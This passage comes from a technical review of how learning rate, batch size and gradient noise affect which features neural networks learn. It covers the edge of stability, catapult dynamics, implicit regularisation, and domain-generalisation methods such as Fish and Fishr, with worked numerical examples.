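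Mislabelled examples are another problem, because they also look like confident errors. If five of the 97 aligned examples in the minibatch have the wrong label, then at a margin of 5 they supply 58% of the gradient, and the three conflicting examples supply 35%. Conflicting examples are evidence against only the spurious feature, but mislabelled ones are also evidence against the core feature. Much of each large step could therefore go towards fitting wrong labels. In all six planted-cue datasets, the core features predict the training labels perfectly, so these experiments don't show how much label noise would remove the benefit.

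Barsbey and colleagues say their work is far from an end-to-end explanation and that they haven't studied how several spurious features interact. They did test one rival explanation, that high learning rates protect a network by making it about equally confident on all examples. If so, the average losses on aligned and conflicting examples should be closer together at high rates, but on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST they were closer at low rates.

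The results of Mirzaie and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the confident-error account. They report that full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise, doesn't reduce reliance on spurious features and may increase it. But the confident-error account doesn't require minibatches, because three conflicting examples in a hundred would dominate the loss just as much if the gradient came from the entire training set. Noise might still push the margin past its balance point. With 2.5% conflicting examples, about 8% of minibatches of 100 contain none, compared with 67% of minibatches of 16. A run of such batches would only raise the network's confidence in the cue, until the next conflicting example produced a very large error. Small batches and large learning rates would then work through the same mechanism, but this is a conjecture.

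## Why would step size change which features a network learns?

Large steps make some solutions too unstable for training to settle on, and they delay the learning of patterns that need small, precise adjustments. Several theories start from one of these facts. Unlike Barsbey and colleagues' account, which relies on confident mistakes, most of these theories are meant to explain why large steps improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Only an experiment with patched photographs and a theorem about shortcuts deal directly with shifted data, and the theorem doesn't compare large steps with small ones.

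### The stability limit

Take a bowl-shaped loss ½λx², where x is the distance of a weight from its best value and λ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the bowl bends. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, the weight moves steadily towards the bottom. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the weight jumps across the bottom at every step but lands a little closer each time. Above 2 it lands further away each time, and the error grows without limit. So the weight can settle only if

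λ < 2/η

At η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at η = 0.01 it is 200.

A network's loss has many directions, each with its own curvature, and some can be unstable while others are fine. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. Starting from an error of 1 in both, 20 steps give:

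| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Error in the steep direction | Error in the shallow direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | 38 | 0.10 |

The larger rate makes faster progress in the shallow direction and none at all in the steep one.

### When the training sample is misleading

How sharply the loss curves along a direction depends on the training data. A feature that appears in many training examples contributes to many gradients, so the loss curves sharply along it, even if the feature is common only by chance. *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020) gives an example that isolates this effect.

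There are two types of input, A and B, which are equally common in the world, and the model has one weight for each. The training set has only three examples. With probability 3/4 it contains both types, so one of them, say A, appears twice. If a and b are the errors in the two weights, then

training loss = ⅔a² + ⅓b²

test loss = ½a² + ½b²

The training loss is twice as steep in the A direction as in the B direction, although A matters no more than B in the test. With very small steps, the model fits A quickly and B slowly. By the time the training loss falls to a small value ε, nearly all the remaining error is in B, and the test loss is close to 1.5ε.

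Suppose training starts with a learning rate of 1.5 instead. The curvatures are 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B, so A is exactly at the stability limit and its error flips sign at every step without shrinking, while the error in B falls to zero in one step. Once the learning rate drops, the model fits A and stops at the same training loss ε, but the remaining error is all in A, so the test loss is only 0.75ε. Both runs end at the same training loss and have no gradient noise, so the difference in test loss comes from the learning rate.

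Nakkiran's result is about ordinary test data, but the same arithmetic works for a shift. Suppose both errors start at 1 and training stops at a loss of 0.01. The test losses are then:

| Share of B in the test data | Small steps throughout | Large steps, then small |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0146 | 0.0075 |
| 90% | 0.0256 | 0.0015 |
| 10% | 0.0036 | 0.0135 |

Large steps help far more than they did on ordinary test data if the shift makes B more common, but they hurt if it makes A more common. So avoiding steep directions improves robustness only when the features that dominate the training sample matter less in the new environment. This is often true of spurious features, but the mechanism affects core features in the same way when they are common.

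The example also needs training to stop early, because both runs would reach the same weights if they continued to zero loss. Nakkiran points out that networks trained with cross-entropy always stop short of zero loss, but he also notes that real losses have many separate basins, while the loss in his example has one. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) continues this line of work, again with plain gradient descent and no noise.

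### The edge of stability

The curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move. The usual summary is the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, or equivalently the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent and found that sharpness almost always rises for as long as training is stable, which they called progressive sharpening. In one image network trained on CIFAR-10, with steps small enough to approximate a continuous path, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

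At ordinary step sizes, the sharpness soon reaches 2/η. Cohen and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, and the sharpness climbed to 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, more widely at each step, as they would in a bowl that was too steep. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training didn't diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

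Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 made the sharpness start rising at once, and it stopped near 300. The learning rate η therefore limits the sharpness to about 2/η, and training stays near that limit most of the time. Explaining why the oscillations don't grow without bound is a hard mathematical problem. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and explained why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) is a more recent attempt at a theory.

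A ceiling on sharpness means that networks trained at different learning rates reach different solutions, but it doesn't follow that they learn better features. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim about generalisation on any kind of test data. With minibatches, sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower.

The effect of momentum casts doubt on whether the sharpness ceiling explains reduced reliance on spurious features. With a momentum coefficient μ, the ceiling becomes (2 + 2μ)/η. Raising μ from 0.1 to 0.99 at a fixed learning rate η raises the ceiling from 2.2/η to 3.98/η, which allows the network to become almost twice as sharp. If a low ceiling discouraged reliance on spurious features, more momentum should have made Barsbey and colleagues' networks worse. Instead, it helped about as much as a higher learning rate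 did. The comparison is loose, because they trained with minibatches and the formula is for full-batch training.

### The catapult effect

What happens if the learning rate is above the limit from the very first step? Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked this out for a network simple enough to solve. It has n hidden neurons, no non-linearity and one training example, whose target is 0. If f is the network's output and λ the curvature, a step of gradient descent changes them as follows:

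f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

In a wide network n is large, so the terms containing f²/n are negligible at first. While they are, the curvature stays at its initial value λ₀ and each step multiplies the output by 1 − ηλ₀, as in the bowl. If η is below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks to zero and the curvature hardly changes.

Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀ the output grows. Once f² is comparable to n, the second equation comes into play, and since ηλ − 4 is negative, the curvature falls. It keeps falling until it is below 2/η, after which training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. With n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2 and η = 1.5, the stability limit is 1.33 and the equations give:

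| Step | Output f | Loss f²/2 | Curvature λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

The loss rises more than 300-fold and then falls sharply, and the network ends up in a much flatter region than where it started. When the learning rate η is above 4/λ₀, ηλ − 4 is positive, so the curvature grows along with the output and training diverges.

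Real networks behaved much like this, although those with the common ReLU non-linearity could train at rates up to about 12/λ₀. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) reports that the change at 2/λ₀ becomes sharper as networks get wider. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also finds a catapult effect with logistic loss when the data meet certain separability conditions, but leaves non-linear networks as an open problem.

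Lewkowycz and colleagues then measured accuracy on ordinary test images. For a fixed number of steps, the best learning rate was always above 2/λ₀. They note that this comparison favours large steps, so they also compared runs at equal training time (η times the number of steps). A Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 still did best above 2/λ₀. For a plainer convolutional network, accuracy was flat up to the maximum rate and did not correlate with curvature. A catapult therefore doesn't guarantee better generalisation, even on ordinary data.

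Lewkowycz and colleagues trained these networks with squared error, so inflated logits can't be the only reason large steps help. They didn't test for spurious features, but they hypothesised that catapults might make a network less sensitive to out-of-distribution disturbances in its hidden layers.

### Lazy and rich training

At learning rates below 2/λ₀, a very wide network is in the lazy regime, where training leaves the internal features nearly unchanged and only adjusts how the network combines them. In the rich regime, training also changes the features. A lazy network can't develop a detector for a core feature, so it can only use what its random starting weights already respond to. That is more likely to include a simple cue such as colour than the shape of an animal.

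Step size alone does not determine whether a network is lazy or rich, because laziness also requires great width and a suitable scaling of the weights. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* says roughly that very small rates make networks lazy, but this is too simple for networks of ordinary width. The curvature of a lazy network would stay constant, yet Cohen and colleagues saw it grow more than 300-fold with the smallest possible steps, so those weights were clearly not staying near their initial values.

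Even with a large learning rate, a network doesn't stay in the rich regime throughout training. In one experiment, Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a network on a small set of handwritten digits for ten steps, then replaced it with a linear approximation, whose features can't change. The approximation matched the full network's accuracy for rates up to about 4/λ₀, so nearly all the useful change in features had happened within those ten steps. Such early change would fit Barsbey and colleagues' finding that a high rate matters mostly at the start, although their networks needed up to 1,000 steps.

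### The order in which patterns are learned

Li, Wei and Ma (2019) propose in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* that step size matters because it changes which patterns a network learns first. They wanted to explain a familiar training curve. A network trained with a small learning rate at first does better on both training and validation data than one trained with a large rate, but the second network quickly overtakes it once the large rate is lowered.

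Their data contain two patterns:

- The noisy pattern is easy to fit, because a single flat boundary separates the two labels. But it has a great many dimensions, so the network needs many examples to find the right boundary.
- The clean pattern consists of three nearly identical directions in a row. The middle one has one label and the outer two have the other, so no flat boundary works. A network can memorise the three directions from a few examples, provided its neurons switch on and off at just the right places.

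In the simplified version, 20% of the training examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the clean one, and 60% contain both.

A network with a small learning rate memorises the clean pattern almost at once. It then correctly classifies the 60% of examples that contain both patterns, so those examples produce almost no gradient. The network therefore has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern, which is too few.

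With a large learning rate, noise in the updates keeps changing which neurons are on, so the network can't hold the delicate arrangement that the clean pattern needs. Instead, it learns the noisy pattern from all the examples that contain it, which are 80% of the total. The rate has to fall eventually because, until it does, the network can do no better than chance on the 20% of examples that contain only the clean pattern. Each of these has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, so the average loss can't fall much below 0.14. After the decay, the network memorises the clean pattern from these examples and keeps what it has learned about the noisy one.

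Li and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-layer network with Gaussian noise added to each gradient. With N training examples in d dimensions, the large initial rate reduces the test error by a factor of roughly √(d/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. The network trained at the small rate reaches an equal or lower training loss, so it isn't undertrained. The test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

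Li and colleagues tested networks under a distribution shift by training them on CIFAR-10 images, most with an added patch, and testing them on images without it. The patch measured 7 by 7 pixels, was easy to memorise and identified the label. About 20% of training images had no patch, 16% had only the patch and 64% had both the image and the patch. A network with a small learning rate learned the patch very quickly, while one with a large rate ignored it until the rate decayed. On the test images, the small-rate network scored 70%, compared with around 83% for a small-rate network trained on the ordinary dataset.

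That 13-point drop measures the damage from the patch at a small learning rate, not the advantage of a large one. Some of the drop may be due to the 16% of training images that contained no photograph. Still, the experiment covers a case that confident mistakes can't explain, because the patch never contradicted the label. A large learning rate could still help by giving the network time to learn from the photographs before the patch made them unnecessary.

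The network trained with the large learning rate did eventually learn the patch. Testing it on images without patches shows whether it can classify them without that cue, but not which feature it would use if the patch indicated one class and the photograph another.

In this theory, large steps favour patterns that a flat boundary can separate and delay those that need precise non-linear arrangements. This helps if the spurious feature is clean but intricate, but a large learning rate could delay the core feature instead if that is complicated and the spurious one is simple. Most of the planted cues that Barsbey and colleagues used, such as colour, are both simple and clean, a combination that Li and colleagues' data don't include.

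### Sparse features

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, studied what happens while the training loss is on a plateau. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its error on ordinary test images ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the step size and its schedule. Staying on the plateau for longer improved the final result.

One proposed explanation is that large steps keep the gradient noise high, and this noise shrinks any feature that the network doesn't need. Large steps make the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, so the loss stops falling. Examples that the network fits perfectly contribute no gradient, so the size of the noise depends on the loss and stays high when the loss does.

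Noise that pushes equally in both directions can still shrink weights, because its effects multiply. Suppose each random change multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1, but one change of each kind leaves the weight at 0.75 of its original size, and twenty of each leave it at 0.3%. The training loss pulls useful weights back up, while useless ones decay towards zero. When the learning rate falls, the network fits the data with the few features that remain.

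Earlier work had proved this for diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by a product of two weights and add up the results. In these networks, under suitable assumptions, this kind of noise leads to the sparsest solution that fits the training data. For other networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, supported by experiments on networks of increasing complexity.

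Whether a sparse network is robust depends on the training data. On Colored MNIST, a network that relies on colour must also memorise the exceptions, so using shape alone is probably sparser. But if colour fitted every label, as shape does, sparsity would give no reason to prefer shape, and a network that needed only one simple colour detector might well be sparser than one that recognised digits.

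### How large should the initial rate be?

All these accounts favour "large" steps without specifying a size. *Where do large learning rates lead us* gives the most precise answer. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of fixed rates, then either switched to a small rate or averaged the weights from several points in training. They kept the overall size of the weights constant because, in networks with normalisation layers, each step has less effect as the weights grow.

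Training converged at low learning rates. At medium rates the loss settled at a noisy plateau, and at high rates the network did no better than guessing. The best starting rates were in a narrow band just above the point where training stops converging. Networks that started in this band reached equally good solutions after switching to any small rate. Those solutions lay in a single basin, since mixing the weights of two of them usually gave another good network. Lower starting rates led to worse minima. Starting rates in the upper part of the plateau range also gave worse results, though gradually lowering the rate through the good band made up much of the difference.

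The sparsity result also holds only up to the top of the good range of initial learning rates. Below that limit, networks trained on synthetic data with known features relied on fewer and more relevant features as the initial rate rose. The accuracy figures are for ordinary test images, so the best range for shifted data could be somewhat different.

The same paper draws on an idea from Rosenfeld and Risteski that links large steps to spurious features more directly. Photographs of planes and ships both tend to have blue backgrounds. A step that ties blue more closely to "plane" lowers the loss on planes but raises it on ships, so the gradients from the two classes oppose each other. On this view, large steps lead the network to discard such unreliable features.

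The writer Gwern goes much further in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), which he labels a speculative proposal. He suggests that human brains generalise well because they are enormously overparameterised and learn at something like a very high learning rate. Artificial networks with far more parameters, trained the same way on small and varied datasets, might then be catapulted into a region of the loss landscape where they generalise as people do. They would perform badly until late in training and memorise little. To test this, he proposes training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and then evaluating them on adversarial and difficult examples in arithmetic and image classification. His proposal extrapolates far beyond the existing experiments, in which the useful range of learning rates was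 narrow and the catapult effect did not guarantee better accuracy.

### A theorem in which the shortcut wins

A theoretical result from June 2026 seems to point the other way. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained with logistic loss on fresh minibatches. Each input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature is whether the first two numbers are equal (XOR), which determines the label. The third number is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label except in a share p of the examples. The rest are irrelevant.

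LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% on those where it fails. A test set made up only of examples where the shortcut fails is a shifted one, and random guessing would score 50% on it. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn XOR.

Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, the two layers align so that every neuron's response to the shortcut pushes the output in the right direction for most examples. In the second, the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially, and by the end the network predicts from the shortcut alone. In the third, which takes up most of training, the network is confident on the examples where the shortcut matches the label, so they produce little gradient. This slows the growth of the shortcut, but it nearly stops the growth of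 the core feature, which needs the same gradients.

The proof requires small initial weights, large minibatches, a small learning rate (well below 1/log³d), and a p that shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d. The theorem holds for every learning rate in the permitted range, and a higher rate within that range only shortens training. It doesn't compare small steps with large ones or cover rates near the stability limit.

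The assumption about p, the share of conflicting examples, matters even more. If p stays fixed, the shortcut stops growing once the margin reaches log((1 − p)/p), the same balance point as in the confident-mistakes account. The margin can overshoot that point, after which the shortcut weakens and the core feature can grow.

In simulations with d = 100 where conflicting examples were common enough, some neurons learned XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The network kept the shortcut, because separate groups of neurons ended up responding to the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this case only for an idealised single neuron. Its equations give the time the core feature needs to overtake a fully developed shortcut. With an initial core weight of 0.01 and η = 0.05, this takes about 250 steps if 10% of examples conflict and about 1,180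 if 1% do.

Barsbey and colleagues' datasets, with 2.5% to 10% conflicting examples, resemble the simulations more than the theorem, so the two sets of results are compatible. A larger learning rate might speed up the recovery by carrying the margin further past its balance point. The simulations all used the same learning rate, so they can't confirm this.

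## What does gradient noise add to the effect of step size?

Gradient noise steers training towards weights where different minibatches give similar gradients. Large steps have a related effect even without noise, because they favour regions where the loss is less steep. A calculation published in 2020 and 2021 separates the two effects and implies that the make-up of the minibatches could affect performance on shifted data. However, most experiments on gradient noise measure accuracy only on test data from the training distribution.

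### The penalty in a finite step

Gradient descent measures the slope at one point and follows it for a whole step, although the slope changes along the way. With infinitely small steps, the weights would follow a smooth path known as gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a slightly different loss whose gradient flow passes closer to the points where the real steps land. If L is the training loss and g its gradient, that loss is

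L + (η/4)‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g. The bowl from the previous section gives a quick check. When the learning rate times the curvature is 0.2, one real step leaves 80% of the error. Over the same time, gradient flow on the original loss leaves 81.9%, and on the modified loss 80.2%.

This penalty describes an effect of taking finite steps, not a term added to the loss, and it grows with the learning rate. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has to output 4 when the input is 1. The weights a = b = 2 fit exactly, and so do a = 8 and b = 0.5. But for a given small error, the squared gradient is proportional to a² + b², which is 8 in the first case and about 64 in the second. The penalty therefore favours training paths that lead to balanced weights. In experiments with a model of this kind, Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning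 rates led to solutions with smaller weights.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it is the same for every exact fit. It can affect which exact fit training reaches only by changing the path training takes. It also doesn't help training escape a local minimum.

### What minibatches add

Barrett and Dherin's theory covers only full-batch training. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to SGD. Suppose one pass through the data consists of m minibatches in random order, and let gₖ be the gradient on minibatch k. Averaged over all possible orders, the weights at the end of the pass lie close to gradient flow on

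L + (η/4m) Σ‖gₖ‖²

The penalty arises because each step changes the gradient that the next minibatch produces. Across all possible minibatch orders, every pair of different minibatches interacts in this way, but no minibatch follows itself, so none interacts with itself. Gradient flow on the full loss would include these self-interactions, and the penalty corrects for their absence.

Since g is the average of the minibatch gradients, the penalty splits into two parts:

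(η/4m) Σ‖gₖ‖² = (η/4)‖g‖² + (η/4m) Σ‖gₖ − g‖²

The part with ‖g‖² is Barrett and Dherin's penalty on steepness, which is present even without gradient noise. The other part penalises disagreement between minibatches, so it disappears in full-batch training. For example, suppose two minibatches have gradients of 3 and −1 for some weight, so that the full gradient is 1. The steepness penalty is then η/4 and the disagreement penalty is η. If both minibatches had a gradient of 1, the full gradient would be the same but the disagreement penalty would be zero.

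For randomly drawn minibatches, the disagreement penalty is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (η/B), while the steepness penalty depends only on the learning rate. This fits what Mirzaie and colleagues report, that small batches reduce reliance on spurious features and full-batch training doesn't. The confident-mistakes account might also explain the benefit of small batches.

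The calculation assumes plain SGD at a constant learning rate, a smooth loss, and one visit to each example per pass. It describes the average over many orderings of the data and ignores how far individual runs stray from that average. The most demanding assumption is that mη, the learning rate times the number of steps in a pass, is small even when multiplied by the curvature. Smith and colleagues got their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of about 0.016 and a batch size of 32, which makes mη about 24. They call the assumption extreme and say that terms they left out may matter in practice.

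The formula also fails near the stability limit. If the learning rate times the curvature is 1.5, a real step in the bowl overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side with half the original error. Gradient flow on the modified loss would stay on the same side, with 7% of the original error. So the penalty can't describe catapults or the oscillations at the edge of stability, and Smith and colleagues leave open how much these effects contribute to the benefits of SGD.

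Later work has extended the theory. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a version for single steps, in which each minibatch's loss has its own penalty of (η/4)‖gₖ‖². *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same kind of analysis to Adam and a related optimiser, RMSProp.

### Minibatches from a single environment

The disagreement penalty has a direct connection to distribution shift if each minibatch comes from one environment. Suppose the training images come equally from hospitals A and B, and no minibatch mixes the two. Leaving aside the noise within each hospital, the disagreement penalty becomes

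(η/16)‖g_A − g_B‖²

where g_A and g_B are the average gradients on the two hospitals' images. A small linear model shows what this favours. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let the core feature always equal the label. The spurious feature is also +1 or −1, and its correlation with the label is r_A in one hospital and r_B in the other. The model adds up c times the core feature and s times the spurious one, and trains on half the squared error. Working out the gradients gives

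‖g_A − g_B‖² = (r_A − r_B)² [(1 − c)² + s²]

The penalty is zero only when c = 1 and s = 0, where the model ignores the spurious feature. At any other weights, the two hospitals' gradients differ because the spurious feature is more useful in one hospital than in the other. If the feature were equally correlated with the label in both, the penalty would be zero at all weights, and nothing in training would indicate that the feature might fail in a third hospital.

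The penalty is weak, though. If the spurious feature matches the label for 90% of images in one hospital and 60% in the other, its correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty on the spurious weight s is 0.00225s², compared with a ½s² term in the loss itself. The penalty is 100 times smaller still when each minibatch contains 100 images drawn at random from both hospitals, because the proportion from each hospital then varies only by chance.

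### Making agreement an explicit objective

Several methods for training on data from known environments strengthen this effect by building it into the training procedure. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compare four of them:

| Method | What it does with the gradients |
|---|---|
| IGA | Minimises ‖g_A − g_B‖² |
| Fish | Increases the dot product g_A · g_B |
| AND-mask | Changes a weight only when the environments agree on the direction |
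| Fishr | Makes the variance of single-example gradients similar in every environment |

IGA minimises the same quantity as the disagreement penalty and has the same weakness. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* that if a model fits every training environment perfectly, all the gradients are zero, so the IGA penalty is also zero and doesn't favour a different model. A network that relies on colour and memorises the exceptions would therefore incur no penalty.

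Fish, which Shi and colleagues introduced, is close to ordinary SGD. It copies the weights and, for each environment in random order, takes one SGD step with the copy on a minibatch from that environment. It then moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy. Moving them all the way would be plain SGD with one environment per minibatch. The interaction between successive steps increases the dot product of two environments' gradients, which is positive when a small step that helps one environment also helps the other.

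Fish behaved as the theory suggests in a simple linear example. One feature predicted the label with 93% accuracy everywhere, while each of two training environments had its own spurious feature that was 97% accurate there. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the training data but only 57% in a new environment, whereas Fish reached 93% on both.

Shi and colleagues also built a dataset of coloured squares and ovals in which each environment has its own colour for each shape. The test data use the same colours but assign them to the shapes at random. All the methods classified the training data perfectly. With ten environments, Fish scored 100% in one test comparison and ordinary training scored 50%, no better than guessing. Ordinary training caught up only when there were 40 or more environments, and so many more colours to memorise.

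To find out whether the grouping mattered, they ran Fish again with randomly mixed minibatches. The table shows test accuracy (%), with the worst-group score for FMoW:

| Dataset | Fish, one environment per minibatch | Fish, random minibatches | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FMoW | 34.3 | 33.4 | 31.7 |
| VLCS | 77.6 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
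| OfficeHome | 68.6 | 66.5 | 66.5 |

On the coloured shapes, the procedure made the network rely less on colour when it used the grouping, but not when it used ordinary minibatch noise. On the four datasets of real images, the grouping made a difference of at most about 2 points.

Gains are similarly modest on controlled benchmarks. DomainBed combines seven image datasets with common rules for tuning and choosing models, and tests each model on an environment that was absent from its training data. In results from 2021, Fish averaged 67.1% accuracy and ordinary training averaged 67.0%. Fish scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary training on DomainNet and 2.1 points lower on Terra Incognita. On the benchmark's version of Colored MNIST, all ten methods compared scored between 51.5% and 52.0%.

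Fish did better on WILDS, a benchmark of real shifts such as new hospitals and new camera locations. It beat all the other methods on four of six datasets. The largest gain was on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, where Fish reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, against 58.1% in Shi and colleagues' own run of ordinary training. Fish did worse than ordinary training on wildlife photographs from 324 locations, scoring 22.0 against 25.1, while the best method scored 32.8. Shi and colleagues suspect that such methods work poorly when there are very many environments.

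AND-mask seems to have done worse. Ramé and colleagues say it performs poorly on DomainBed's real datasets, partly because it ignores gradient size and can leave training stuck at weights where the environments disagree.

Fishr, a method developed by Ramé and colleagues, compares how much the gradients of single examples vary within each environment. This variance approximates the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves 20 times as sharply in hospital B as in hospital A along some direction, a change in that direction that adds 0.01 to A's loss adds 0.2 to B's. Matching the variances should reduce such mismatches. Unlike SGD noise, which discourages disagreement between examples in general, Fishr allows it if the amount is the same in each environment. Ramé and colleagues report that Fishr was the only method to beat ordinary training on all five of DomainBed's real datasets, and that none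 of the earlier approaches had done significantly better than ordinary training under controlled tuning.

These methods support the idea that agreement between environments can improve robustness. They are weaker evidence about gradient noise because they require each example to be labelled with its environment, and ordinary minibatches don't use those labels.

### Is it the noise or the length of the steps?

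Smith and colleagues tested their penalty by adding it explicitly to the loss. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of about 0.002, which is too small for the best test accuracy, and replaced η in the penalty with an adjustable coefficient. The penalty substantially improved test accuracy. The best coefficient was 0.016, the same as the best learning rate without the penalty, as the theory would suggest.

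That alone doesn't show whether steepness or disagreement mattered, because the explicit penalty contained both. A further experiment suggests that disagreement mattered. At a fixed learning rate, different batch sizes gave similar accuracy as long as the ratio of the coefficient to the batch size stayed the same. The disagreement penalty depends on this ratio, while the steepness penalty doesn't depend on batch size.

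They also shortened the steps by taking n steps on each minibatch, each 1/n as long, instead of one full step. To a first approximation, this leaves the total movement and the noise unchanged but makes the penalty only 1/n as strong. With the best learning rate for each n, accuracy fell from 93.5% for ordinary SGD to 88.8% for n = 16, even though n = 16 meant 16 times as many updates. Accuracy should have stayed the same if only the amount of noise mattered. So noise helped this network much less when the steps were short, as the formula implies, since the disagreement penalty is proportional to η.

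Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, did the reverse and varied the noise while holding both the learning rate and the batch size fixed. Their method draws two independent minibatches, with gradients g₁ and g₂, and updates the weights using

αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂

The two weights add up to 1, so the average update is the same as in ordinary training, but the variance of the noise is α² + (1 − α)² times as large. That is 5 times at α = 2 and 181 times at α = 10.

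In experiments with three networks trained with Adam, each run stopped at the same training loss. At a batch size of 5,000, test accuracy rose and then fell as the noise increased. On CIFAR-10 it peaked at 88.26%, compared with 88.05% without extra noise at the best batch size, 100. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 61.53% and 61.40%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Adding noise to a large batch therefore matched the benefit of a small batch but added little to it.

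Because the learning rate stayed fixed, this experiment isolates the effect of noise better than most learning-rate experiments do. But Mori and Ueda, like Smith and colleagues, measured accuracy only on ordinary test images. The closest results for shifted data come from the batch-size experiments on planted cues, where a smaller batch also means more updates per pass. One could avoid that complication by using Mori and Ueda's method to train networks on Colored MNIST at several values of α, stopping them all at the same training loss, and testing them on digits with random colours.

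The result of such a test is hard to predict. Mori and Ueda suggest that strong noise drives the weights away from solutions at which single-example gradients vary a lot, which leaves solutions based on features that many examples share. A spurious feature that works for 97.5% of examples is also widely shared. The gradients of the remaining 2.5% do disagree with the rest, so noise could drive the weights away from the spurious feature, but mislabelled examples also create disagreement.

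### Does the kind of noise matter?

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* that the benefits of SGD's noise don't depend on the shape of its distribution, which usually isn't a bell curve. They describe a minibatch as a set of random weights on the training examples, equal for those in the minibatch and zero for the rest. One can replace these with other random weights, for example from a bell curve, that have the same average and covariance. The covariance records how large the noise is in each direction and how it is correlated between directions.

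For linear regression, Wu and colleagues proved the same upper bound on the error for noise of either kind. This is because the gradient of a quadratic loss is linear in the weights, so the noise adds up and the expected final loss depends only on the noise's mean and covariance. They report that their experiments with neural networks agree. Both the theorem and the experiments concern new data from the training distribution.

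The covariance of the noise does matter. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with SGD noise generalised better than models trained with noise of the same overall size but equal strength in every direction. In the hospital example, differences between the hospitals produce noise mainly in the weights that the spurious feature affects. If the noise were spread evenly over a large network, most of it would fall on other weights.

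Replacing one kind of noise with another doesn't show that training needs noise. Smith and colleagues' explicit penalty suggests that a suitable objective can provide at least part of the benefit, and Nakkiran's example shows that large steps can help without noise.

### How noise changes Muon

Gradient noise doesn't change the average update in plain SGD, but it can when the optimiser rescales the gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, study this in Muon, whose updates are about equally strong in every direction. They argue that Muon learns strong and weak features at the same time when there is no noise, but that small-batch noise makes it learn the strong ones first.

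Their main model is a network of two linear layers that has to learn a matrix. Under suitable assumptions, the matrix breaks up into separate features. Let a be the strength a feature should have and u its strength so far. Apart from constants that affect only the speed, u grows at the following rates:

gradient descent: u(a − u)

Muon without noise: √u, until u reaches a

Muon with strong noise: √u(a − u)

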